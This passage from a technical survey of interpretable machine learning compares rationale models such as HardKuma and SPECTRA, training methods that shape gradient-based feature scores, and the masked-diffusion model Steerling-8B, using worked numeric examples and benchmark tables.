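$$\nabla_\theta C = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\,\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

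This is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so the training program can estimate it by drawing a few masks, multiplying each one's loss by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results.

The gradient estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong on any one draw. Suppose a single word has selection probability $p = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.1 with the word and 0.3 without it. The average loss is $0.1p + 0.3(1-p)$, so its gradient is −0.2, and training should raise $p$. If the draw selects the word, the estimate is $0.1 \times 1/p = 0.2$, which has the wrong sign. If the draw leaves the word out, the estimate is $0.3 \times (-1/(1-p)) = -0.6$, which is three times too large. The two estimates average to −0.2, but a real text has many words and training draws only a few masks for it, so the estimates are very noisy.

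A common remedy is to subtract a typical loss before multiplying. Subtracting 0.2 here gives the correct value, −0.2, for both draws. In practice, the correction doesn't always help. *SPECTRA* compared Lei and colleagues' method with and without subtracting a running average of the loss. The correction raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.76 to 0.78 on film-review sentences but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.56 on hotel reviews.

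### Results on beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested whether their model selected words about the aspect of the beer it was rating. They used 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by the aspect it described, such as appearance or smell. Precision was the share of selected words that came from sentences about the rated aspect.

For appearance, the model selected 14% of the words with a precision of 96.3%. Selecting the words with the highest weights in an attention model gave a precision of 80.6% at 13% of the words. A simpler selector that chose each word independently reached 94.8%.

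This is a large improvement, but precision here measures plausibility, or whether the selected words come from the sentences people would look in. Even a comma from the right sentence counts as correct. Lei and colleagues had also tried to make the task clearer by training, for each aspect, on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen because the ratings for different aspects were less closely related. Reviewers who like a beer's smell usually like its taste too, so a model could otherwise predict one rating from words about the other.

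In a second test, the model selected parts of questions from a technical support forum, and the team used those parts to find similar questions. With about 12% of the words, the retrieval score was 54.6, slightly higher than the 53.0 from the full body of each question. The questions' titles scored highest, at 60.0. So a short selection can leave out distracting detail, although the people who wrote the titles did this better than the model.

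### Aiming for a length

Lei and colleagues' method has noisy gradients and no direct way to set a rationale's length, so they tried several values of $\lambda_1$ until rationales were neither too long nor too short. Bastings and colleagues address both problems with random mask entries that can each be exactly 0, exactly 1 or any value in between.

They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, which the selector sets separately for each word. The probability of a value of at most $k$ has a simple formula:

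$$F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b$$

The next step is to stretch the range to, say, −0.1 to 1.1 by computing $t = -0.1 + 1.2k$. Finally, clipping sets anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. The result is called HardKuma.

An entry is 0 whenever $k$ is at most $0.1/1.2 = 1/12$, and 1 whenever $k$ is at least $1.1/1.2 = 11/12$. For $a = b = 0.5$, the formula gives

$$P(0) = F(1/12) \approx 0.157, \qquad P(1) = 1 - F(11/12) \approx 0.206$$

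The remaining 64% of draws are fractions, which let a word through at reduced strength. Training can shift $a$ and $b$ so that fractions become rarer.

The advantage over a coin flip is that all the randomness comes from a number $u$, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, that has nothing to do with the selector. The formula for $k$ in terms of $u$ is

$$k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}$$

With $a = b = 0.5$, drawing $u = 0.1$ gives a mask entry of 0, $u = 0.5$ gives about 0.575 and $u = 0.9$ gives 1. For a fixed $u$ the entry is an ordinary function of $a$ and $b$, so the gradient of the prediction error can pass through it to the selector, and REINFORCE is unnecessary. (The gradient is zero where clipping has occurred, so this signal comes from the fractional draws.)

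The formula for $P(0)$ also makes the expected length easy to compute. If $q_t = 1 - P(z_t = 0)$ is the probability that word $t$ gets through at all, then for independent draws

$$\text{expected length} = \sum_t q_t, \qquad \text{expected transitions} = \sum_t \big[q_t(1-q_{t+1}) + (1-q_t)\,q_{t+1}\big]$$

Suppose the selector gives "gorgeous", "ruby" and "red" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each of the other three words 0.2. The expected length is 3 words, computed from six terms, and the expected number of transitions is 2.32, computed from five. Neither requires a sum over all 64 masks.

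With a formula for the expected length $R$, training can aim for a target $r$. Bastings and colleagues replace the fixed penalty weight with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training:

$$\max_\lambda \min_{\phi,\theta}\; \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,(R - r)$$

where $\phi$ and $\theta$ are now the parameters of the selector and the predictor. While rationales are too long, $R - r$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises, which makes each word more expensive. If they get too short, $\lambda$ falls. The developer specifies the length, and training finds the price that produces it.

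On the beer reviews they used this only for length. Contiguity still had a fixed penalty weight, chosen from four values. The table gives the precision for three aspects:

| | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words selected | 13–14% | 7% | 7% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

HardKuma's clearest gain was on palate, where the older method had the most room to improve.

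They also used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences with five classes from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the text, HardKuma scored 45.8% on the test set, against 42.2% for their version of Lei and colleagues' model and 47.4% for a model that received the full text. Most of the words it dropped were ones people had labelled neutral, which is reassuring. But a rationale that keeps 40% of the text is hard to call short on this task.

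### A limit on every text

*SPECTRA* removes randomness altogether. Its selector gives each word a score $s_t$, and the model looks for the best mask with at most $B$ words:

$$\max_{z \in \{0,1\}^n}\; \sum_t s_t z_t + r\sum_t z_t z_{t+1} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_t z_t \le B$$

The number $r$ is a bonus for each pair of neighbouring words that are both in the rationale.

The program finds the best mask without trying them all by going through the text from left to right. For every word and every number of words already used, it keeps only the best total that includes the word and the best total that leaves it out. For 145 words and a budget of 15, this takes a few thousand steps.

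*SPECTRA* enforces the budget strictly but only encourages contiguity through a bonus, which was 0.001 or 0.005 in the experiments. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "gorgeous", 0.5 for "faint", 0.4 for "ruby", 0.3 for "red" and zero for the rest. With a budget of three and a bonus of 0.005, "gorgeous ruby red" totals $1.6 + 2 \times 0.005 = 1.61$, while "gorgeous ruby" plus "faint" totals $1.8 + 0.005 = 1.805$. The split selection scores higher unless the bonus exceeds 0.2, so a small bonus mostly matters when selections have nearly equal scores. The same left-to-right search could also strictly limit the number of phrases if it counted how many had begun, but *SPECTRA* doesn't include such a limit.

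Choosing the best mask has the same gradient problem as a coin flip, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the mask unchanged. *SPECTRA* avoids this by allowing fractional entries and subtracting $\frac{1}{2}\sum_t z_t^2$ from the total score. For a single word with score $s$, $sz - \frac{1}{2}z^2$ is largest when $z$ equals $s$, clipped to between 0 and 1, so the entry changes smoothly with the score. Training can then use exact gradients without sampling. At test time the model divides all scores by 0.001, which pushes the entries towards 0 or 1.

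The comparison with earlier models used five random seeds (different starting points for training). Lei and colleagues' model tended to select all of the text or none of it, as Jain and colleagues had also found, so *SPECTRA*'s team kept its highest-scoring words up to a set length. The last column gives the F1 agreement with the words people had marked in beer reviews, with the range across seeds:

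| | Sentiment, SST (F1) | Hotel reviews (F1) | Agreement with people, beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.83 | 0.87 | |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| *SPECTRA* | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

(SST has two classes here, so these scores aren't comparable with the five-class results above.) *SPECTRA*'s main advantage over HardKuma is reliability. HardKuma needed careful tuning, and some of its runs ended up with empty rationales. But its best run matched human annotations much more closely than any run of *SPECTRA*, and on hotel reviews HardKuma was better on average, 0.52 to 0.37. *SPECTRA* also takes longer to train. One pass through a set of long movie reviews took 600 seconds, against 120 for HardKuma.

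The preference for contiguity does seem to increase agreement with human annotations. In *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024) built a related model with and without a bonus for selecting neighbouring words. On beer reviews, the bonus raised agreement from 0.42 to 0.63, while the prediction error rose from 0.017 to 0.020. Some of the gain is probably due to the annotations, since people had marked whole sentences, which contiguous selections match better.

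### A price, an average and a limit

Of the ways these models control a rationale's form, a fixed penalty is the weakest. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using one whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, because the penalty's weight sets a trade-off without fixing the level the model reaches. The developer has to retrain the model with different weights until it reaches the required level. In an example where half of a network's parameters had to be zero, this took seven training runs, while a method with an adjustable multiplier needed one.

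Sometimes no penalty per word produces the rationale length the developer wants. Suppose the developer wants two words, and the best one-word rationale for a text has an error of 0.30, the best two-word rationale 0.28 and the best three-word rationale 0.10. The model prefers two words to one only if the penalty is below 0.02, and two words to three only if it is above 0.18. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the model will select either one word or three.

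A target for the average length is stronger, since the developer at least states the desired length. But it constrains only the average, so a model can meet a two-word target exactly without ever selecting two words. If many texts have the errors in this example, a model that must average two words does best by selecting one word in half of the texts and three in the other half. Its mean error is then 0.20, compared with 0.28 if it selects two words every time.

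A model can also miss its target completely. In the five HardKuma runs on beer reviews, the average rationale ranged from 0% to 17% of the text. Bastings and colleagues tried adding a target to Lei and colleagues' coin-flip masks and found training unstable, with some models selecting every word. Ramirez and colleagues also note that a constraint satisfied on the training data may not hold on new data.

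A hard limit applies to each text separately, so a limit of two words guarantees that every rationale in the example has at most two words. This guarantee raises the error from 0.20 to 0.28.

| Control | Example | What it settles about the next text's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Lei and colleagues | Nothing |
| Target for the average | HardKuma | Nothing about this text, only a likely average over many similar texts |
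| Hard limit | *SPECTRA* | Its length can't exceed the limit |

Many recent models fall between the first two rows. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use a common version that penalizes the number of transitions and the distance between the share of words selected and a preset level. The level is explicit, but the penalty's weight is still fixed. Dai and Goebel square the distance and had to tune the weight. When the target was 15% of an image, their largest model selected 18.5% on average at the smallest weight they tried, and larger weights reduced this to 15%.

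*SPECTRA*'s budget limits the total weight of the mask, so it guarantees a maximum number of words only when every mask entry is 0 or 1. If two words tie for a single place, the relaxed version can give each a weight of 0.5, and both reach the predictor even though the weights add up to 1. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), which uses *SPECTRA* to decide which words in a text to rewrite, therefore slightly overstates the guarantee when it says that the budget ensures a maximum number of tokens. A developer who needs a strict word limit should check for fractional weights or round them off.

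### What the architecture guarantees

Rationale models are distinctive for their guarantee about the words they leave out. Liu and colleagues call it "certification of exclusion" and describe it as a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. Their description is nearly right but needs a condition.

Let $g$ be the selector and $f$ the predictor, and write the mask as $m = g(x)$. The prediction is $f(m \odot x)$, where $\odot$ means multiplying each word's embedding by its mask entry. Now change the text to $x'$ by replacing only words whose mask entry is 0. Since zero times anything is zero, $m \odot x' = m \odot x$, and therefore

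$$f(m \odot x') = f(m \odot x)$$

With the mask held fixed, changing an unselected word can't change the prediction, whatever the text or the replacement word. A gradient of zero is much weaker evidence because it applies only to very small changes.

The condition matters because the selector receives the whole text. In the beer review, the model selected "gorgeous ruby red" and predicted 0.90. If "faint" becomes "heavenly" and the mask stays the same, the prediction is still exactly 0.90. But the complete model computes $f(g(x') \odot x')$ on the new review, and the new mask $g(x')$ may be different. The selector might now pick "smells heavenly", which could change the prediction. So an unselected word can affect the prediction, but only by affecting which words the selector chooses.

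The guarantee also depends on how developers build the model. An unselected word's mask entry has to be exactly zero, but HardKuma can give a word a fraction, even at test time, if that is the most likely outcome. Masking has to happen before the predictor combines information from different words. Dai and Goebel zero out the embeddings at the start of the predictor, which is early enough. Santos and colleagues instead give the predictor a single vector that combines the selected positions. If the values at those positions already contain information from neighbouring words, information from unselected words can reach the predictor.

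Finally, the zeros that replace unselected words stay in place, so the predictor receives the positions of the gaps as well as the selected words. A selector can use the gaps to pass its own prediction to the predictor, which is known as encoding.

Within these limits, the guarantee is useful even when a rationale looks wrong. Dai and Goebel imagine a model that predicts cancer from a radiology report and gives the hospital's name as its rationale. This rationale would score poorly on agreement with doctors, who would have picked out the symptoms. Dai and Goebel argue that it works as intended, because it exposes a pattern the model learned from biased data and so lets people know not to rely on the prediction. They therefore prefer to judge rationale models by their accuracy at a given rationale length.

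### Making these models easier to train

By that standard, the main obstacle is training. Dai and Goebel describe a "chicken and egg" problem in which the selector learns which words matter from the predictor's errors, but the predictor can learn the task only from the words the selector gives it. Both perform poorly at the start. Lei and colleagues' selectors also had low precision early in training and improved only after some exploration.

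Restricting a model to part of its input reduces accuracy more in smaller networks. Dai and Goebel trained image classifiers of three sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let each predictor use about 15% of the image. The largest lost 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with using the whole image, and the smallest lost 17.

The proposed remedy, REKD, is distillation, training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher is a rationale model that has already learned to select and predict. For each input, the student learns from the teacher's selection probability for every feature and from its class probabilities. The student still learns from its own selections and errors too, with a weight of 0.3 against 0.7 for imitation.

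The masks are random, as in Lei and colleagues' model, but training doesn't use REINFORCE. The predictor receives a mask of zeros and ones, and the gradient calculation replaces it with a smooth approximation. A temperature setting controls how sharp this approximation is. It starts soft, which keeps the gradients stable, and gradually sharpens. The teacher's probabilities follow the same schedule, so the student first learns the rough location of the relevant features and later which ones to select.

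The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs. The rationales cover about 15% of each image or 10% of each movie review:

| Student | Whole input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smallest | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, middle | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100, smallest | 90.3% | 64.5% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100, middle | 94.4% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
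| Movie reviews, smallest | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Movie reviews, middle | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |

Most of the gain comes from learning what to select. On CIFAR-10, the smallest student reached 93.0% when it imitated only the teacher's selections, but only 65% when it imitated only the predictions. With no teacher, it reached 79.7%. This fits the chicken-and-egg account, since good predictions are hard to imitate from the wrong part of an image.

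On movie reviews, the students trained with a teacher did better than models of the same size that received the whole text. But the whole-text models had no teacher, so this result doesn't show that selecting words improves accuracy.

Distillation also needs a teacher that has already solved the problem. On CIFAR-100, which Dai and Goebel grouped into 20 broad classes, the largest model averaged 83.0% accuracy with rationales and 94.7% with whole images. With a teacher, the mid-sized student reached 84.5%, slightly above the largest model's average with rationales, but the smallest reached only 77.7%. Both were still far less accurate than whole-image models of the same size. For a harder task, 15% of the image may be too little, or even the largest model may not find the right 15%. REKD also has no contiguity term, so its rationales can consist of scattered words or patches.

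## The case for training a model so that its feature scores hold

A third approach keeps the whole input and a score for every feature, but changes how the model is trained so that the scores mean more. Some versions push the gradients towards a desired pattern. Others train the model on the kind of altered input that a score describes.

The explanation is then no longer purely post-hoc. The scores are still computed after training, but the developers trained the network with them in mind, so the approach can't explain a model that is already in use.

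### Penalizing gradients in the wrong places

The most direct version is to mark the features a model shouldn't use and penalize its gradients there. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set $A_d = 1$ for each feature $d$ that someone had marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. If $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, the penalty for one input is

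$$\lambda \sum_d \Big( A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k \Big)^2$$

and training minimizes this along with the usual prediction error. In the beer review, someone who wants a model to judge only appearance could mark "smells" and "faint". Large gradients at those two words would then raise the loss, while the other four words would be unaffected.

Rewarding large gradients at the relevant words would be a poor alternative because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and when a model is already confident, even a relevant word should have a small gradient.

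The main test used images of handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same network on normal digits. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the normal level. The penalty improved accuracy here only because the network had been relying on a shortcut that the researchers knew about.

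The penalty's strength is hard to choose because validation data usually contain the same shortcut, which makes validation accuracy a poor guide. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the prediction error are about equal in size. If the penalty is far larger, the network does no better than guessing.

They kept the penalty soft on purpose, since people can mark the wrong features. With two classes, the penalty vanishes at $\hat{y}_1 = 0.5$, where a marked feature could most easily change the prediction, however much that feature matters. This happens because the inner derivative is $(1 - 2\hat{y}_1)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two classes' raw scores.

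If nobody has marked which features to avoid, the same method can search for alternative networks. It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients on each example, and trains another network not to rely on them. On the digits with gray squares, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy. An expert can then choose among networks that are similarly accurate for different reasons.

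Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, applied a similar idea to text but scored words by deletion instead of gradients. A word's score is the average change in the prediction when phrases containing it are deleted. Training penalizes the scores of words outside the passages that experts marked. For texts without expert marks, it penalizes all scores, so that the model depends on fewer words. Accuracy didn't always improve on the ordinary test set, but it rose significantly on new data from outside that set.

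### Masking what the gradient ignores

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, do without human marks. For each training input $x$, their method replaces the $k$ features with the lowest gradients, which gives an altered input $\tilde{x}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

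where the second term measures how far the predictions for $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ differ and is zero if they are the same. To keep it low, the model has to become insensitive to the features it already used least, so their gradients shrink further. In text, each replaced word becomes a copy of the last high-gradient word before it. If "smells" and "faint" have the lowest gradients, the beer review turns into "Pours gorgeous ruby red red red".

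The table gives the effect on plain gradient scores for three text datasets. (A good score has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.)

| | Ordinary training | Saliency guided training | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
| Movie reviews, sufficiency | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
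| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

(The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.) Every number improves, but the gain is large only on the movie reviews. On the other two datasets, randomly chosen words were still more sufficient than the words with the highest gradients.

The gain in sufficiency also comes partly from the training objective. The model is trained to keep its prediction when low-gradient words are removed, which is very close to what the sufficiency test measures. A lower sufficiency score may mean that the model has adapted to texts with missing words, even if its feature scores rank words no better than before.

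These text models were recurrent networks, an older design. The evidence is less favorable for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Ismail and colleagues measured the precision and recall of six scoring methods on artificial time series in which they knew the informative features. Saliency guided training improved 11 of the 12 results with a convolutional network but made 9 of the 12 worse with a transformer.

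They report no loss of accuracy, but training a CIFAR-10 model took about 3.3 times as long (124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each, instead of 118 at 24 seconds) and needed twice the memory.

### Choosing the shape of the gradient

Adversarial training was originally developed to protect networks against tiny hostile changes to their input. For each training image, it looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed image. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) showed in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* that the limit placed on $\delta$ determines what kind of gradient map the training favors.

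If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$, a small change raises the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. Suppose each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst change then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

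Training on worst-case images therefore roughly amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient (the sum of its absolute values). For a given image, the loss gradient is proportional to the gradient of the correct class's probability, so the penalty also acts on the saliency map.

The L1 norm favors sparse gradients. Suppose two classes differ by 2 units at one pixel and by 1 unit at another, and a linear model's output must differ by 2 between them. Weights of (1, 0) achieve this, and so do weights of (0.8, 0.4). The absolute weights sum to 1 and 1.2, so an L1 penalty favors the weights that use only the first pixel, whereas the squared weights sum to 1 and 0.8, so a squared penalty favors those that use both.

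To favor connected maps, Gong and colleagues divide the image into patches and limit the Euclidean length of the change within each patch. The penalty becomes the sum over patches of the gradient's length in that patch, called a group norm. Take four pixels, with pixels 1 and 2 in one patch and pixels 3 and 4 in another:

| Gradient | L1 norm | Group norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 7 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
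| (3, 0, 4, 0) | 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The L1 norm is the same for both maps, while the group norm is lower for the one that stays within a patch. The group norm's effect is similar to that of the penalty on transitions in rationale models, but weaker. It penalizes two neighbouring patches as much as two at opposite corners, and it penalizes an object twice if the object lies across a patch boundary.

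The same reasoning works for any convex penalty on the gradient. A developer can choose that penalty first, then use its Fenchel conjugate to find the matching limit or penalty on $\delta$.

Gong and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. A higher Gini index means a sparser map. DiffROAR compares the class information left after deleting the lowest-scored pixels with that left after deleting the highest-scored ones. A higher DiffROAR is better.

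| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5% | 1.8% | 89.0% |
| L1 norm, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 56.7% | 3.0% | 90.5% |
| L1 norm, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 62.0% | 2.1% | 84.1% |
| L1 norm, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 65.5% | 2.0% | 78.9% |
| Group norm, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 50.1% | 2.6% | 86.8% |
| Group norm, $\varepsilon = 1.00$ | 52.7% | 0.4% | 83.8% |

The weakest L1 penalty made the map much sparser with no loss of accuracy. The strongest lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the drops as "zero or only minor". Sparser maps weren't reliably more informative. DiffROAR was highest with the weakest L1 penalty, and with the strongest group norm penalty it fell well below its value under ordinary training.

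The sparse map is the network's actual gradient, so it avoids the loss of fidelity that comes from trimming a finished map. The adversarial step also seems to matter in practice. When Gong and colleagues instead added the penalty directly to the loss, as Ross and colleagues had done for marked features, the maps remained unstructured.

They also used the method to make saliency maps resemble maps of where bird experts looked. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the two maps rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The saliency maps are more plausible and are still true gradients. But because the network was trained to produce this resemblance, the resemblance is no longer evidence that the network found the experts' features by itself.

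### Why adversarial training gives sparse gradients

The approximation above describes the loss around one image but doesn't establish which network training produces. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a result about this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes.

They let the dataset and the hidden layer grow while two other quantities shrink at matched rates: the limit $\varepsilon$ on the adversarial change, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In that limit, the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. (Strictly, some subsequence of them does.) Among all classifiers with that loss, it is one that minimizes

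$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

The integral is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data, $[f]$ measures the complexity of the network, and $\alpha$ is the ratio of weight decay to $\varepsilon$. The L1 penalty therefore works as a tie-breaker between equally good classifiers, and in the limit it does not reduce accuracy.

Whether the tie-breaker produces exact zeros depends on $\alpha$. For a linear classifier, the expression is the L1 norm of the weights plus $\alpha$ times their Euclidean length. In the two-pixel example, the best weight for the second pixel is exactly zero when $\alpha$ is at most 1 and nonzero when $\alpha$ is larger.

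The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual method only for certain loss functions, and it doesn't cover deep networks. Lunk and colleagues tested deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the L1 norm of the gradients fell and a larger share of them came close to zero. Accuracy stayed near that of ordinary training when $\varepsilon$ was small but fell at larger values. In the controls, which are the most convincing part, neither weight decay nor adversarial training with a Euclidean limit made the gradients sparser, as one would expect if the per-pixel limit is responsible.

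### Making a missing word familiar

Everything so far shapes the response to small changes, whereas people often want to know what would happen if a word weren't there at all. The company Guide Labs builds its case on that larger change. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its team defines the score of token $i$ as

$$a_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of the output token and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ replaced by something that stands for "no information".

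The paper's two conditions for faithfulness are agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the change the intervention causes, and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the change implied by the scores alone. Suppose "gorgeous" has a score of 0.22 and the tolerance is 0.05. The score holds if hiding the word lowers the output by 0.20, but not if it lowers the output by only 0.10.

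Blanking out a word is a valid intervention if the model's training included interventions of that kind. An ordinary language model has rarely, if ever, been trained on text with a word blanked out, so its output for such text is extrapolation. A large drop in the output might come mostly from the strangeness of the input rather than from the loss of that word.

Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, meets this condition through masked diffusion. During training, the model has to restore random tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token, so it learns to treat a mask as a missing word. It generates text the same way, by filling in blocks of 64 masks. In instruction tuning, Guide Labs also masked parts of the user's prompt, which the model never has to restore, so that prompts with missing words would remain familiar.

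Steerling-8B computes its token scores using integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. The model was trained on both ends of the path from mask to word, but not on the mixtures in between, such as an embedding that is 30% word and 70% mask. This contradicts the paper's claim that the whole path consists of states the model was trained on.

Integrated gradients can also disagree with the effect of masking a word. It usually moves all the words along the path together, so completeness fixes only the sum of their scores. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), it gives each feature a score of 3, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 6. Moving only the word being scored would solve this, because completeness would make its score equal to the effect of masking it. But occlusion, which masks the word and runs the model again, gives the same number with far less computation. Mask training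 is therefore a better argument for occlusion than for gradients.

The paper's four interpretability metrics don't settle whether feature scores hold, because they all concern concepts. Before Steerling-8B outputs a token, a concept module splits its internal state into contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones and a remainder. For this last step, the architecture ensures that the contributions add up exactly to the token's logit. In the base model, concepts account for 88% of the logit by the paper's measure, which adds up the absolute sizes of the parts. We can infer little from this about whether a token's score predicts the effect of masking it.

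### What Steerling-8B gives up

Guide Labs compares the model with open models of similar size, most of them trained with far more compute. Those compared with the base model took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train.

| | Steerling-8B | Range of peers | Mean of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, seven tests | 51.6% | 48.2–67.3% | 57.8% |
| Instruction-tuned models, six tests | 33.6% | 27.9–55.4% | 45.4% |

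The gap is about 6 points for the base model and 12 after instruction tuning. The peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so we can't infer from the comparison how such a model would do against current frontier systems.

The gap also can't be attributed to interpretability alone, because the models differ in data and compute. The paper has a cleaner experiment, which trains small models with and without the concept module and finds only a small, fixed effect on how their loss improves with compute. But that experiment isolates the effect of concepts. For token scores, we need to know how training with masks instead of predicting the next token affects performance, and the paper's losses for those two kinds of model aren't comparable. One encouraging sign is LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of the same size without a concept module, which averaged 61.8% on the base tests, slightly above Llama 3's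 60.0%.

Too much masking harms the model. During Steerling-8B's main training run, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. To test whether heavy masking caused the drop, Guide Labs continued training from the final checkpoint in two short runs. MMLU reached 41.6% with masking rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but only 28.0% with rates around 80%. Training with masked words helps the feature scores, but a model that receives mostly masks has little context to learn from.

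Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result. Its product Clarity serves Steerling-8B to users, so the company gains if interpretability requires few trade-offs. Others can easily check the benchmark figures, but the claim that the model is "interpretable" depends much more on the company's own definitions and metrics.

### No limit on the number of features

None of these methods guarantees short explanations. An L1 penalty lowers the sum of absolute gradients on the training data, but every word of a new 1,000-word text can still have a small nonzero score. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity as the share of gradients below a threshold, so the gradients they counted weren't necessarily zero.

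Requiring scores to agree with the effects of masking can even rule out a short list of important words. Suppose masking any one of ten words lowers the output by 0.04, and the tolerance is 0.01. Each word then needs a score between 0.03 and 0.05, so setting seven scores to zero would make those seven wrong. If a model relies slightly on many words, faithful scores must be spread across those words too. *SPECTRA* avoids this by preventing its predictor from using more than a few words.

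Steerling-8B has a hard limit of this kind, but on concepts rather than input tokens. Its architecture lets at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a token's logit and discards the rest. A similar limit on input tokens would make it something like a rationale model, with the same risk of losing accuracy when the evidence is spread over a long text.

Mask training lets users check the scores on the text at hand. They can mask a word, run the model again and compare the change in output with the word's score, without having to wonder whether the difference arose only because masked text was unlike the training data.

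## Whether a short, connected form can be imposed after training

Changing a model's training doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. That person may want one short phrase instead of a score for every word, but a gradient method can't supply it on request. The model, the input and the scoring rule determine every score, and none of them includes the user's preferred length. If the scores don't already have the desired form, the user has to edit them, switch to another rule or change the model. Norm-regularized adversarial training and a built-in word budget like the one in *SPECTRA* both change the model, so only editing the scores or switching rules explains the model in use.

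Suppose a model adds up the contributions of ten words, each contributing 0.1 to a total of 1. Any three words then carry 0.3 of the output. A better scoring method can't raise this figure, because the evidence is spread over all ten words.

Contiguity can cost even more than shortness. Take six words with these scores:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

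The three highest scores, at words 1, 4 and 6, add up to 0.85. The highest-scoring run of three adjacent words, 4 to 6, adds up to 0.60. So limiting the explanation to three words loses 0.15, and requiring them to be adjacent loses another 0.25.

### A model that needs every feature

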